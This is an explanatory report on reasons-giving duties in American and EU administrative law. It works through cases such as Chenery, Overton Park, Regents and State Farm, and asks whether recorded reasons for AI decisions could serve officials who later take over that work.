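# Reasons-giving duties in administrative law as a model for records of AI decisions

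## Why the reasons behind a decision need to be kept

Administrative law governs how public bodies make rules and decide individual cases, and what courts may do when those bodies go wrong. In many countries it requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, an obligation called a reasons-giving duty. Courts in the United States and the European Union can set a decision aside because the stated reasons are missing or inadequate, even if the decision might have been defensible. Governments now hand some of their work to artificial intelligence, which raises the question of whether similar duties could preserve the reasons for an AI's decisions for the people who may later have to take the work back.

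Suppose a county uses an AI system to award hardship grants for six years, then hands the work to four officials. They find a record of every outcome, with the date, the amount and the software version. They notice that from the third year on, the system refused self-employed applicants about twice as often as before. The law may have changed, somebody may have told the system to save money, the system may have detected a real pattern of fraud, or an update may have broken something. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the officials cannot tell from the files which one is true.

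The county is invented, but governments already use AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites the US government's inventory of AI in federal agencies, updated in April 2026, which lists 3,611 reported uses, 445 of them "high-impact". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) explains that this label applies where the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome, so these uses are closest to the county's case. Agencies also use AI in making policy. Dooling and Ascher's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* mentions a final rule in which the Department of Veterans Affairs implied that AI had played some part but declined to disclose how.

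Counts of federal AI uses are rough. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105% growth in a year across 56 agencies, while Brookings reports 69% across 41. They start from different totals for 2024 (1,757 against roughly 2,130, to judge by Brookings' percentages). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not report their uses. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) lets agencies certify that they use some off-the-shelf products without listing each use, though they must list every high-impact one. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage are at the pilot stage or earlier. Brookings also found that over 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information on risk controls such as testing, monitoring and appeals. Even a complete entry would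 describe a system without giving the reasons for any single decision.

### What a successor may want to do

A successor here means a person or body that takes over a function and its past decisions from whoever or whatever made them. The county's officials may want to review, continue or reverse the old decisions, and a record that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

To review whether a decision was lawful and sound at the time, the officials need the facts the system had, the rule it applied, and the reason that connects the two. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) holds that a useful explanation must answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The officials cannot answer any of these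 questions about the self-employed applicants.

Officials who continue the system's work must decide cases it never saw. Many different policies would fit the same list of past outcomes, so the officials need the reason in a general form. Deeks (2020), in a study of how the US government gives reasons in secret, imagines a president who sends troops to Mali to persuade Malians to reject radical Islam. Commanders who know this purpose will choose differently where to post the troops, and in what posture, from commanders who know only the order. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) offers similar evidence from an experiment on handing over unfinished work. Handover reports that combined the outgoing workers' own accounts with automatic system data scored higher for usefulness than reports from either source alone. The workers' accounts also held much strategic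 knowledge that methods built around the current state of the task failed to capture. The scores were estimates, though, and nobody had yet tried to resume the work from the reports.

Before officials reverse a decision, by cancelling or changing it, they need to know what it depended on so that they can tell whether that still holds. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, turns this into a test of whether what the agent returns includes the condition for reversing it. The officials also need to know which alternatives the system rejected, or they may bring back an idea that had already failed. And they need to know about reliance interests, meaning the stake of people who arranged their affairs around the existing decision, such as a family that signed a lease because it was relying on a grant.

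Deciding everything afresh is sometimes the best course, but facts become outdated, and the people deciding may no longer be good at it. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human skill it displaced, and that the organisation may be short of trained staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in its own judgment. The argument relies on research into earlier kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how well it applies to present-day AI. If it is right, the successors who most need the old reasons will be the least able to reconstruct them.

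### Logs, explanations and justifications

The county did keep a log, a list of what happened and when. An explanation describes how an output arose, and a justification gives grounds for thinking the output right. People often treat the three as the same thing, and a loan application shows why they should not.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe a bank whose model gives each applicant a risk score between 0 and 1. The bank refuses anyone above a cut-off. One applicant has a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults, and the model returns 0.8. The log would hold the application, the score and the refusal. For an explanation the bank could use SHAP, a method that splits a score into a contribution from each input:

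0.4 (the starting value) + 0.3 (recent defaults) + 0.2 (low income) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

Accurate arithmetic does not settle whether the bank should have refused the loan. Suppose the applicant replies that the defaults came from a short illness and that every payment since has been on time. To answer, the bank would have to justify counting past defaults, both in general and in a case like this one, and the figure of 0.3 does not do that. In another of the paper's examples, the bank cites a rule against lending to people whose debts exceed 45% of income, and defends the rule as a protection against over-indebtedness that must apply to everyone alike. The applicant can dispute that defence or show that it does not fit the case.

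*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation answers "how did the system arrive at the prediction?", and a justification answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification shows why a decision is good but need not describe the process that led to it. For example, a bank could refuse someone for a bad reason and then find a respectable one to justify the refusal.

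Under administrative law, the statement of reasons, the written account that an agency issues with its decision, must justify the decision on the ground on which the agency really acted. Lawyers call a justification that the agency thought of only afterwards a post hoc rationalisation. Whether a stated reason in fact produced the decision is a question of fidelity, which machine-learning papers call "faithfulness". A statement of reasons therefore makes a factual claim about why the agency acted and a normative claim that the decision was justified, and either can be wrong.

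Some AI systems also produce a text that looks like a ready-made statement of reasons. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. Each new fragment depends on the text before it, so the trace can affect the answer, and an operator can save it at the time of the decision. But the trace does not record the calculations that produce it, which run on billions of numbers inside the model, and it may leave out something that mattered. If no one saved the trace, questioning the model years later is a poor substitute, because the model has no record of the case and will compose a new account that may be fluent but wrong. Scoring models like the bank's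 write no trace.

### Agencies, courts and the missing reason

An agency is a public body that makes rules or decides individual cases under powers a legislature has given it. In the United States, the main statute on challenging federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how a challenge works. A person injured by a final agency decision can sue. The court then reviews the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court asks whether the decision was reasonable and whether the agency reasonably explained it. Judges may not substitute their own policy views for the agency's, but they require a rational connection between the facts and the choice (*State Farm*, 1983) and consider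 only the grounds the agency itself gave (*Chenery*, 1943).

When an agency's explanation falls short, the court will typically send the decision back to the agency for more work (remand) or cancel it (vacatur). An agency can therefore lose over a decision it could have defended well because it did not defend it at the time, which gives it a strong incentive to write down its reasons. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as quoted by Mashaw (2012), lists a comparable duty, "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions".

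The American incentive has gaps. Courts generally will not review an agency's choice not to take enforcement action against someone, or how it divides a lump sum of money. The Act's definition of an agency does not cover the President. And courts usually review a decision only when a person with a concrete injury brings a claim, which most people who lose a small grant will never do.

### What the duty is for

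Legal scholars claim several benefits for reasons-giving. Deeks lists five, and *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) lists four that overlap with hers. For this report, they can be grouped into review, discipline, information for the person affected, and guidance for later officials.

The most obvious purpose of recording reasons is review, since a court or a legislature cannot check a ground that it cannot see. The duty also disciplines officials before anyone else reads what they write. An official who must write out reasons is likely to deliberate longer and seek more advice, and may find that the reasons do not stand up. Judges say that an opinion sometimes "won't write", a phrase Deeks takes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. The person affected can use the reasons to decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble and what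 to argue in it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) identifies a particular need for reasons when officials use complex statistical methods, since citizens may suspect a missing link between the known facts and what the government did to them.

Reasons guide later officials because they are general. Deeks observes that if a president declines to target a member of the militant group al-Shabaab on the ground that the relevant statute does not cover the group, officials will expect the same answer about the next member. The reason is a kind of promise about similar cases, although a later government can break it if it accepts some political damage.

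Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that giving reasons keeps many of its benefits when a machine decides. They argue that it works mostly by putting pressure on human deciders, who care about their reputation, their colleagues' approval and being overruled, whereas a prediction machine cannot feel that pressure. Explanations can still make a machine's decisions look authoritative, even when they are persuasive but unreliable. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes harm the people it is meant to protect.

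This is a serious objection to any hope that an AI will decide better because it has to give reasons. It is a weaker objection to keeping the record for successors, because the county's officials can learn from the record whether or not writing it improved the original decision. But it does remove one ordinary ground for trusting the record, which is that a human official who writes a false statement of reasons has something to lose.

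Another difficulty is that courts and legislatures created these duties mainly for review, for discipline and for the person affected, rather than for successors. Deeks's list of audiences for an agency's public reasons includes White House reviewers, other agencies, Congress, the courts, regulated parties and the general public. She mentions future administrations only later, as an audience for secret reasons, and calls them "imagined, but nevertheless powerful".

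The law on government records comes closer. A federal regulation, eCFR's *What records are required to provide for adequate documentation of agency business*, tells agencies to keep records that help officials "and their successors in office" to act. Anderson (2022), writing as the Interior Department's chief lawyer, told its bureaus in *Compiling Contemporaneous Decision Files* to build the file for a decision while making it, include the options they rejected, and record what employees know before they leave their roles. That is very nearly what the county needed. But Anderson's stated concern was public scrutiny and lawsuits, and an agency can keep all its papers without any of them giving a reason for the decision.

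Doshi-Velez and colleagues also point out that explanations take time, so a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague would see fewer patients. Society therefore tends to demand an explanation only where a decision affects someone else, where knowing about a mistake would be useful, and where there is some reason to suspect one. But reasons meant for a successor have to be recorded before anyone suspects a mistake, because the system may be gone by then, as it was when the county's officials noticed the pattern in the refusals. This means recording reasons even though nobody will ever question most of the decisions. A language model can write them quickly, but somebody still has to check them.

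### The argument and its premises

The proposal, then, is to extend a legal duty beyond the purposes that shaped it. An AI system that decides for a public body would issue its reasons with each decision. Those reasons would go into a decision record, the document that says what was decided, by whom, under which rule, on what evidence and why. A successor could later use the record to review, continue or reverse the decision. The argument needs five premises:

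1. Reasons can be fixed at the time. Someone must be able to store them when the system decides, so that nobody can put better ones in their place later.
2. Someone can judge whether the reasons are adequate, meaning specific and complete enough for their reader to use. "The application did not meet the criteria" would fit any refusal the county ever issued.
3. The stated reasons are the true ones. Otherwise an official may cancel a decision because its stated ground has lapsed, when the decision rested on something else that still holds.
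4. Someone enforces the duty. Federal agencies write reasons in the knowledge that a court may cancel their decisions, and the county's system might run for six years without a single case reaching a judge.
5. A newcomer can act on the reasons. A judge needs enough to uphold a decision or send it back. An official has to decide the next application.

A record of reasons can fail on accuracy or clarity alone. The county might have kept a detailed statement for every refusal and still have recorded false reasons, or it might have kept true reasons that only an expert in the old system could follow.

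## The American rule that a decision is judged on its recorded grounds

Since 1943, American law has had a working model for fixing reasons at the time of a decision. A court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, even if the judges, the agency's lawyers or its new head can think of better ones.

### One order, two sets of reasons

The rule takes its name from the Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility company, had to reorganise under a 1935 statute and needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets. Between November 1937 and June 1940, while the company's plans were before the Commission, its officers, directors and controlling shareholders bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares. They bought them through brokers on the open market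 and admitted that they wanted to protect their position in the company. The plan then pending would have converted those shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock.

The Commission refused to let the managers convert their shares on the same terms as everyone else, and required them to surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It accepted that they had bought honestly, openly and at a fair price. But it said that managers are fiduciaries, people who must put the interests of others before their own, and that it was only applying principles by which the courts had already forbidden fiduciaries to trade in this way.

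The Commission had misread the case law, since no court had barred managers from buying their company's shares merely because they were managers. Its lawyers therefore offered the Supreme Court a new ground: managers control the timing and course of a reorganisation, and the Commission knew from long experience how much room for abuse this gave them. The Court agreed that the Commission could have acted on that ground, but refused to uphold the order because the Commission had not done so. It held that judges must measure the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

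In appeals between courts, by contrast, a higher court will affirm a right result reached for the wrong reason, since sending the case back would waste time. The Court explained the exception for agencies by comparing the agency to a jury. When a case depends on a fact that only a jury may find, judges cannot find it themselves if no jury has done so. Congress had likewise asked the Commission to decide what was "fair and equitable" to investors. If the Court had adopted the lawyers' theory, it would have made that policy judgment itself and attributed it to the Commission.

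Justice Hugo Black, one of three dissenters, found the Commission's reasons clear enough already and thought the Court was only requiring it "to use more words". He proved partly right. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the Commission heard no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945. But this time it gave different reasons. It explained that managers in a reorganisation have so much influence over accounts, dividends and timing that they can affect the price they pay. It added that investors might suffer even if the managers meant no harm, and that nobody could realistically prove what the managers had intended.

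In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new decision. Its first ruling had settled only that the original reasons could not support the order, and the Commission then had to "deal with the problem afresh". The Court added, as a corollary, that an agency must state its basis clearly enough that judges need not guess at it. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote the opinion, and the author of the 1943 opinion dissented with Justice Robert Jackson. Jackson protested that the Court was upholding "the identical administrative order" it had recently held invalid, on the same evidence and under the same statute. He thought this made judicial review "a hopeless formality".

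Jackson's criticism is fair if the rule is meant to change results. But the rule is still useful to someone who takes over the files, because it keeps each set of reasons attached to its own decision and date. A new commissioner in 1950 could have seen that the first order rested on a legal mistake and the later one on a judgment about how managers behave, and that only the later judgment was worth revisiting.

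### What goes into the record

The Commission had written an opinion, whereas *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, written by Justice Thurgood Marshall (1971), dealt with a decision that came with no reasons. The Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, had approved a six-lane motorway through a 342-acre park in Memphis, Tennessee. The road would destroy 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest. Federal statutes prohibited him from funding such a road unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the damage. Volpe did not explain why other routes were unsuitable.

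When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government defended Volpe's decision with affidavits (sworn statements) prepared for the lawsuit. The Court dismissed them as post hoc rationalisations and sent the case back for review on "the full administrative record that was before the Secretary at the time".

That phrase is still the working definition of an administrative record. The record typically includes the application, public comments, technical studies, staff findings and letters from outsiders, whether or not they support the decision. It leaves out studies the agency did afterwards and, as a rule, evidence that a challenger first produces in court. Agencies usually assemble the record only after somebody sues. A successor who inherits thousands of unchallenged decisions will therefore find no compiled record for most of them, unless officials built the files as they went,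 as Anderson told the Interior Department's bureaus to do.

Drafts, internal emails and notes of advice usually stay out of the record. Marshall cited *United States v. Morgan* (1941) for the principle that courts should generally avoid inquiring into officials' mental processes. *Morgan* compared officials to judges, whom nobody may question about how they reached a judgment. The exclusion has two usual justifications. The court is reviewing the reasons that the agency officially adopted, so a staff member's private thoughts are irrelevant. Officials would also be less frank with one another if they expected their drafts to turn up in court.

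Such papers can still be revealing. Nine days before the first *Chenery* decision, its author, Justice Felix Frankfurter (1943), wrote to the Chief Justice that the case would have been totally different if the Commission had first issued a general rule. He had decided to convey this "by innuendo rather than explicitly" so that the Commission would not take it as an invitation to issue one. Frankfurter thus left a reason for his wording out of the opinion that made agencies state their grounds. Agencies can keep such papers for their own use even when a court will not look at them, and a successor at the agency may learn more from them than from the official record.

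Marshall required a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a court could question officials who had made findings when they decided. He allowed an exception where officials had made no findings, because questioning them may be the only way to review the decision. The trial judge in the Memphis case could therefore call the officials to testify or let Volpe write findings now, though the judge would have to treat those findings critically because they would be partly post hoc. Justice Black wanted Volpe to redo the whole decision, because he saw "not one word" in the record to suggest that Volpe had tried to obey the statute.

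Justice Harry Blackmun offered a more sympathetic explanation for the thin file. The decisions had taken more than a decade, and Congress had changed the law during that time. Volpe had to answer for some choices that his predecessor and an earlier bureau had made under looser rules, when they had no reason to record what the new statute would require.

Two later cases settled how an agency may add to a brief explanation. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the official who licenses national banks had rejected an application to open one in South Carolina and explained the decision only briefly. An appeals court wanted a trial judge to hear the matter from scratch. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the explanation did give the reason for the decision, which was that the area did not need another bank. Courts had to judge the decision on that finding and the existing record. Judges who needed to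 know more could ask the agency to explain its reason further, but they could not build a new record.

*Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corp.* (1990) concerned the federal insurer of private pensions, which had ordered a bankrupt steelmaker to take back its pension plans. An appeals court faulted the insurer for not giving the company more opportunity to respond to the evidence. The Supreme Court held that judges may not impose procedures that Congress did not require. Judges may insist on an explanation good enough to review, and if the agency has not given one, they may ask for more about "the agency's reasoning at the time of the agency action".

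Suppose the county's AI system had refused a grant, giving the reason "income not verified". If American federal rules applied, the county could later explain which documents were missing and why they mattered, but it could not change the reason to "pattern consistent with fraud" without reopening the case. If the system were no longer available, nobody could expand on a brief reason from memory and the file, as an official who was there could.

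### When the recorded reason is false

Under the *Chenery* rule, courts normally accept an agency's stated ground as its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the two differed. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

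The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office. His staff looked for another department to request it, and the Justice Department did so only after they approached it. The Court held that Ross had the power to add the question and that the evidence before him could have supported doing so. But it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the only reason he had given appeared contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of requiring reasons.

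This was a narrow exception. Roberts accepted that officials often come to a job with policies in mind and may have unstated motives, and that neither fact makes a decision unlawful. He also thought the trial judge had been too quick to order evidence from outside the record, although the government's internal papers, once handed over, justified the order. Without those papers and the officials' testimony, the challengers could hardly have proved the pretext. Holding an agency to the reasons it gave at the time stops it from substituting new ones later, but the original reasons may have been false. Exposing a false reason takes other evidence of how the decision was made, and it is an open question what would serve as that evidence when an AI makes the decision.

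### A successor who brought new reasons

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows what happens when a new official tries to defend a predecessor's decision. In 2012 the department had created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). People who had come to the country as children and had no legal status could apply for a two-year, renewable assurance that the government would not deport them, which the Court called forbearance. Recipients also became eligible for work permits and certain federal benefits. About 700,000 people joined the program.

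The department announced a similar programme for parents in 2014, but a federal appeals court blocked it, mainly on the ground that the department could not make millions of people eligible for benefits as a class. In September 2017, under a new president, the Attorney General advised that DACA had the same legal defect. Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, ended DACA the next day. She cited the Attorney General's letter and the earlier court rulings as her reasons.

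Several groups sued. A trial court in Washington, D.C., found Duke's explanation too thin and gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one. By then Kirstjen Nielsen had succeeded Duke. In June 2018 Nielsen wrote that she "decline[d] to disturb" Duke's decision, and she gave three reasons for thinking it sound:

- DACA was unlawful.
- Even if it was lawful, its legality was doubtful enough that the department should avoid it.
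- It was bad policy. Congress should be the one to grant such relief, officials should decide case by case, and the government should signal that it would enforce the law against everyone.

She added that the interests of people who had relied on DACA did not outweigh these reasons.

According to the Court, an agency whose explanation has failed can either explain its original reasons more fully or take a new decision, for any reasons it likes, following whatever procedures a new decision requires. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. Duke had relied only on illegality. Doubtful legality was a different reason, since an agency may choose to continue a policy that might be illegal but presumably has to do something about one that is. The Court disregarded that reason and the policy arguments, which appeared nowhere in what Duke had written.

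That left Duke's own explanation, which the Court found inadequate by five votes to four. The Attorney General's legal opinion bound her by statute, so the Court did not decide whether DACA was lawful. But that opinion was about benefits, and Duke could have ended those while keeping the assurance against deportation. She never discussed doing so. The Court also compared her explanation with the department's own reasons from 2012, which included the point that these young people "know only this country as home". Duke had not answered those reasons, and the written record from 2012 helped the judges see the omission eight years later.

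Duke had also ignored reliance interests. DACA's recipients had enrolled in degree courses, started businesses, bought homes and had children. A group of employers estimated that replacing them at work would cost $6.3 billion. The government answered that nobody could rely on a programme that ran for two years at a time and expressly created no rights. The Court thought those features might weaken the reliance interests, but said Duke had to weigh them herself. She might have considered a longer wind-down, or letting people finish a degree or a course of medical treatment. She was free to reject these options, provided she had considered the interests at stake.

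Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented on this part of the case. In his view, the ban on post hoc reasons exists to stop lawyers and judges from inventing grounds for an agency. Nielsen was the head of the department, with full authority to keep or drop the policy, and she had issued an official explanation that dealt with reliance. Courts often consider what an agency adds when it rehears a case. He also argued that any stricter limit applied to decisions about individuals, not to a general policy still in force. He found it odd to refuse to consider the department's explanation and then send the case back for one.

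Roberts replied for the majority that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". The government had asked the trial court to leave Duke's decision in place, so it could not present Nielsen's memorandum as a new decision. Eidelson (*Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, 2020) also defends the refusal to consider Nielsen's new reasons, but he had co-written a brief for some of the challengers.

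Kavanaugh expected the ruling to cause only "some delay". Justice Samuel Alito complained that the courts had blocked the rescission for an entire presidential term without holding that it was forbidden. Alito's description proved more accurate, because the department had not completed a new rescission when the administration left office in January 2021. Nielsen could have reduced the risk in 2018 by ending the programme herself, for her own reasons. Courts would still have reviewed those reasons, but could not have ignored them for coming too late.

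New administrations, too, sometimes try to get rid of an inherited rule without going through the procedure for repealing it. A 2024 rule cut the permitted annual level of fine particles in the air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the new administration asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, to cancel the rule after the parties had already argued the case. According to ELR's summary, *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the administration argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and had failed to consider costs. The court refused the request and upheld the rule in June 2026.

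The four officials in the county would face the same choice if a similar rule bound them. They could defend an old refusal on the ground the AI system recorded, or decide the application again in their own names. They could not keep the old decision and give a new reason for it. An applicant would then know whose reasons to answer, and whether those reasons rested on the facts of three years ago or on today's.

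### Arguments over the timing rule

In *Regents* the Supreme Court gave three justifications for the rule. It makes agencies accountable, because the public can respond to an agency's reasons only if they are given at the time, not years later. It gives people some confidence that the reasons are more than a convenient position for a lawsuit. And it spares courts and challengers from "chas[ing] a moving target". Another argument for the rule is that an agency allowed to supply its reasons later might decide first and think the decision through only if somebody sued.

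The incentive argument applies poorly to AI because, as Wasserman Rozen and colleagues note, a machine does not fear being overruled. The incentive may still work on the people who buy and configure the system, if they bear the consequences when its reasons are inadequate. The argument about the moving target carries over well, and may even be stronger for AI, because a language model can produce a plausible new justification in seconds, as often as anyone asks.

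Critics object that remands can be wasteful, and it is not obvious why a court should send back a decision when everybody knows what the agency will do with it. The Commission's 1941 order went to the Supreme Court twice, and the result in 1947 was the same. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires courts to take account of whether an error did any harm. One reply is that a judge who predicts what the agency would have decided comes close to deciding for it. Another is that the *Chenery* remand led the Commission to replace its mistaken 1941 view of the case law with a policy on managers' trading, stated by 1945, that other companies could read.

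Another worry is that an agency that loses a case over a missing reason will list every reason it can think of in its next decision. Black warned in 1943 that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down "in a quagmire of minutiae". Richard Murphy's *Chenery Unmasked* (2012) discusses this complaint and argues for reasonable limits on the duty to give reasons.

Nielsen described her three reasons as "separate and independently sufficient". This helps in court, because the decision stands if any one of them does. But the next Secretary can't tell from it which reason mattered most, or whether Nielsen would have ended the programme for the weakest reason alone. For a successor, this may be the most serious objection. An AI system whose operators wanted to win lawsuits could easily attach ten independently sufficient reasons to every refusal, which would make the refusals harder to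 overturn but also harder to understand.

Excluding late reasons also has a drawback. Nielsen's memorandum explained the department's thinking in 2018 more fully than Duke's had explained its thinking in 2017, and it can still be useful to a historian or a later Secretary even if a court refuses to rely on it. People who keep records for successors can adopt only part of the rule. They can lock the original reasons but let later officials add to the file, labeling every addition with its author and date.

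### Questions of law after *Loper Bright*

Courts are now asking whether the *Chenery* rule still covers every kind of reason. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to find the single best reading for themselves. If a court must interpret the statute itself, it is hard to see why the agency's reasoning should limit the court.

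The D.C. Circuit faced the question on 28 July 2026 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Factories and power plants need a permit for changes that significantly increase their emissions. A 2020 rule let them count a project's reductions as well as its increases at the first stage of the test. Environmental groups argued that the agency had based the rule only on its *Chevron*-era power to choose among readings of an ambiguous statute, and that under *Chenery* the court therefore could not uphold the rule as the best reading of the statute.

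Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, writing for the court, called the application of *Chenery* here "far from certain" and saw "reason to think" that it no longer applies to pure questions of statutory meaning. But the court did not need to decide the point, because the agency had also said in 2020 that its reading was the best one. When an agency gives several grounds, the D.C. Circuit will uphold the decision on one of them if it is clear that the agency would have acted on that ground alone. The court thought that was clear here and went on to uphold the rule.

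Other judges have gone further. *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, describes a ruling in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. MoneyLion* that *Chenery* does not limit the arguments a court may consider about a statute's meaning. In *Matson Navigation v. Department of Transportation*, the judge said that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but that a court must still ask whether *Loper Bright* leaves the agency anything to do on remand.

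The narrower reading fits the Court's 1943 reasoning fairly well. The Court refused to supply a new ground for the Commission's order because doing so required a policy judgment that Congress had given to the Commission alone. That reason doesn't apply to a question of law that belongs to the courts. If the narrower reading prevails, the rule will hold courts to the agency's recorded reasons only where the agency had a real choice to make.

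The same distinction would apply to the county's decisions. A court could decide whether the grant law covers self-employed people without knowing the AI system's reasoning. But how much proof of income to require from them is a choice, and if the system did not record why it began requiring more in the third year, a judge could not work out the reason from the statute. The officials who take over would also want a record of how the system interpreted the law, since it may have applied the same mistake to thousands of people who never went to court.

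## What American courts accept as an adequate reason, and how a successor may change course

An agency that relies only on the reasons it recorded can still lose in court if those reasons are inadequate. The leading American case on adequacy, the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), arose when a new administration tried to undo its predecessor's rule. The case is therefore relevant both to the explanation the county's AI system should have recorded and to the one the four officials would owe if they changed its policy.

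### Airbags, seat belts and a new administration

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets safety standards for American cars. From 1967 Standard 208 required seat belts in every car, but too few people wore them, so the department turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any effort. The two kinds were airbags and automatic belts, which stay fastened to the door and move into place by themselves. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

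In about 60 official notices, the department imposed a passive-restraint requirement, amended it, withdrew it, reimposed it and withdrew it again. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman suspended it. He thought the devices were workable and affordable but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. Early in 1981, after the presidency changed parties, a new Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule because the car industry was in trouble. Later that year NHTSA rescinded the requirement.

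NHTSA explained that the industry's plans had changed. In 1977 it had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict that the rule would raise belt use by even five percentage points. It did not think such a doubtful benefit justified a cost of about $1 billion, and it feared that an expensive, ineffective rule would turn the public against safety measures in general.

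Insurance companies sued, and all nine justices found that this explanation failed to address an obvious alternative. If detachable belts did not work, NHTSA could stop accepting them and require airbags. In its own October 1981 analysis, NHTSA said it had no basis for changing its earlier view that airbags were effective, yet "not one sentence" of its statement discussed an airbags-only rule. The lawyers defending the rescission told the Court that airbags might be hard to fit in small cars and might annoy the public, but under *Chenery* those reasons came too late. The Court did not require agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss airbags because the existing standard already allowed them as one of the two main ways to comply.

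The evidence on seat belts divided the justices five to four. NHTSA had surveyed drivers of cars sold with manual or automatic belts. In Volkswagen Rabbits, belt use averaged 34% with manual belts and 84% with automatic ones. In Chevettes from 1978 and 1979, the figures were 34% and 72%. NHTSA discounted these results because the buyers were unusual and the cars had an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the belt is fastened. The 1980 Chevettes cast some doubt on the interlock explanation, since they had no interlock and use was still 70%. But the Court left it to NHTSA to judge how far the surveys applied to other drivers.

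The majority objected that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. NHTSA's surveys suggested that most people who did not wear belts had forgotten them or found them a nuisance, and that between 20% and 50% of motorists wore them some of the time. Those occasional users might well wear automatic belts more often. The Court held that NHTSA had to consider this possibility, but did not find that they would.

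NHTSA had also rejected nondetachable automatic belts, which let out slack so that the occupant could climb free, saying that people feared being trapped in them. But in 1978 it had approved such a belt for General Motors and said that the release mechanism would not cause serious problems. The Court held that the agency could change its mind if it explained why.

An agency may withdraw a rule because it doubts that the rule will work, but the Court would not accept the phrase "substantial uncertainty" as a reason on its own. The agency has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it should withdraw the rule before looking for more.

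### The four marks of an arbitrary decision

The Court also summarised what normally makes a decision arbitrary, and judges still use its list. An agency fails if it does any of these things:

- It relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. NHTSA had not done this. The Court said it was right to look at costs, though it reminded NHTSA that Congress had put safety first.
- It "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". This was NHTSA's main fault, since it had ignored both the airbags-only rule and the effect of inertia.
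- It gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. NHTSA came close to this when it predicted that the public would hate non-detachable belts as much as it had hated the interlock. The appeals court had found that everything in the record pointed the other way.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it. The Court did not accuse NHTSA of this.

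In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026), Pierce reads the case as resting partly on a factual finding that contradicted the evidence. The Court was more cautious, saying that it was not upsetting NHTSA's view of the facts, only recognising how little the record supported the decision.

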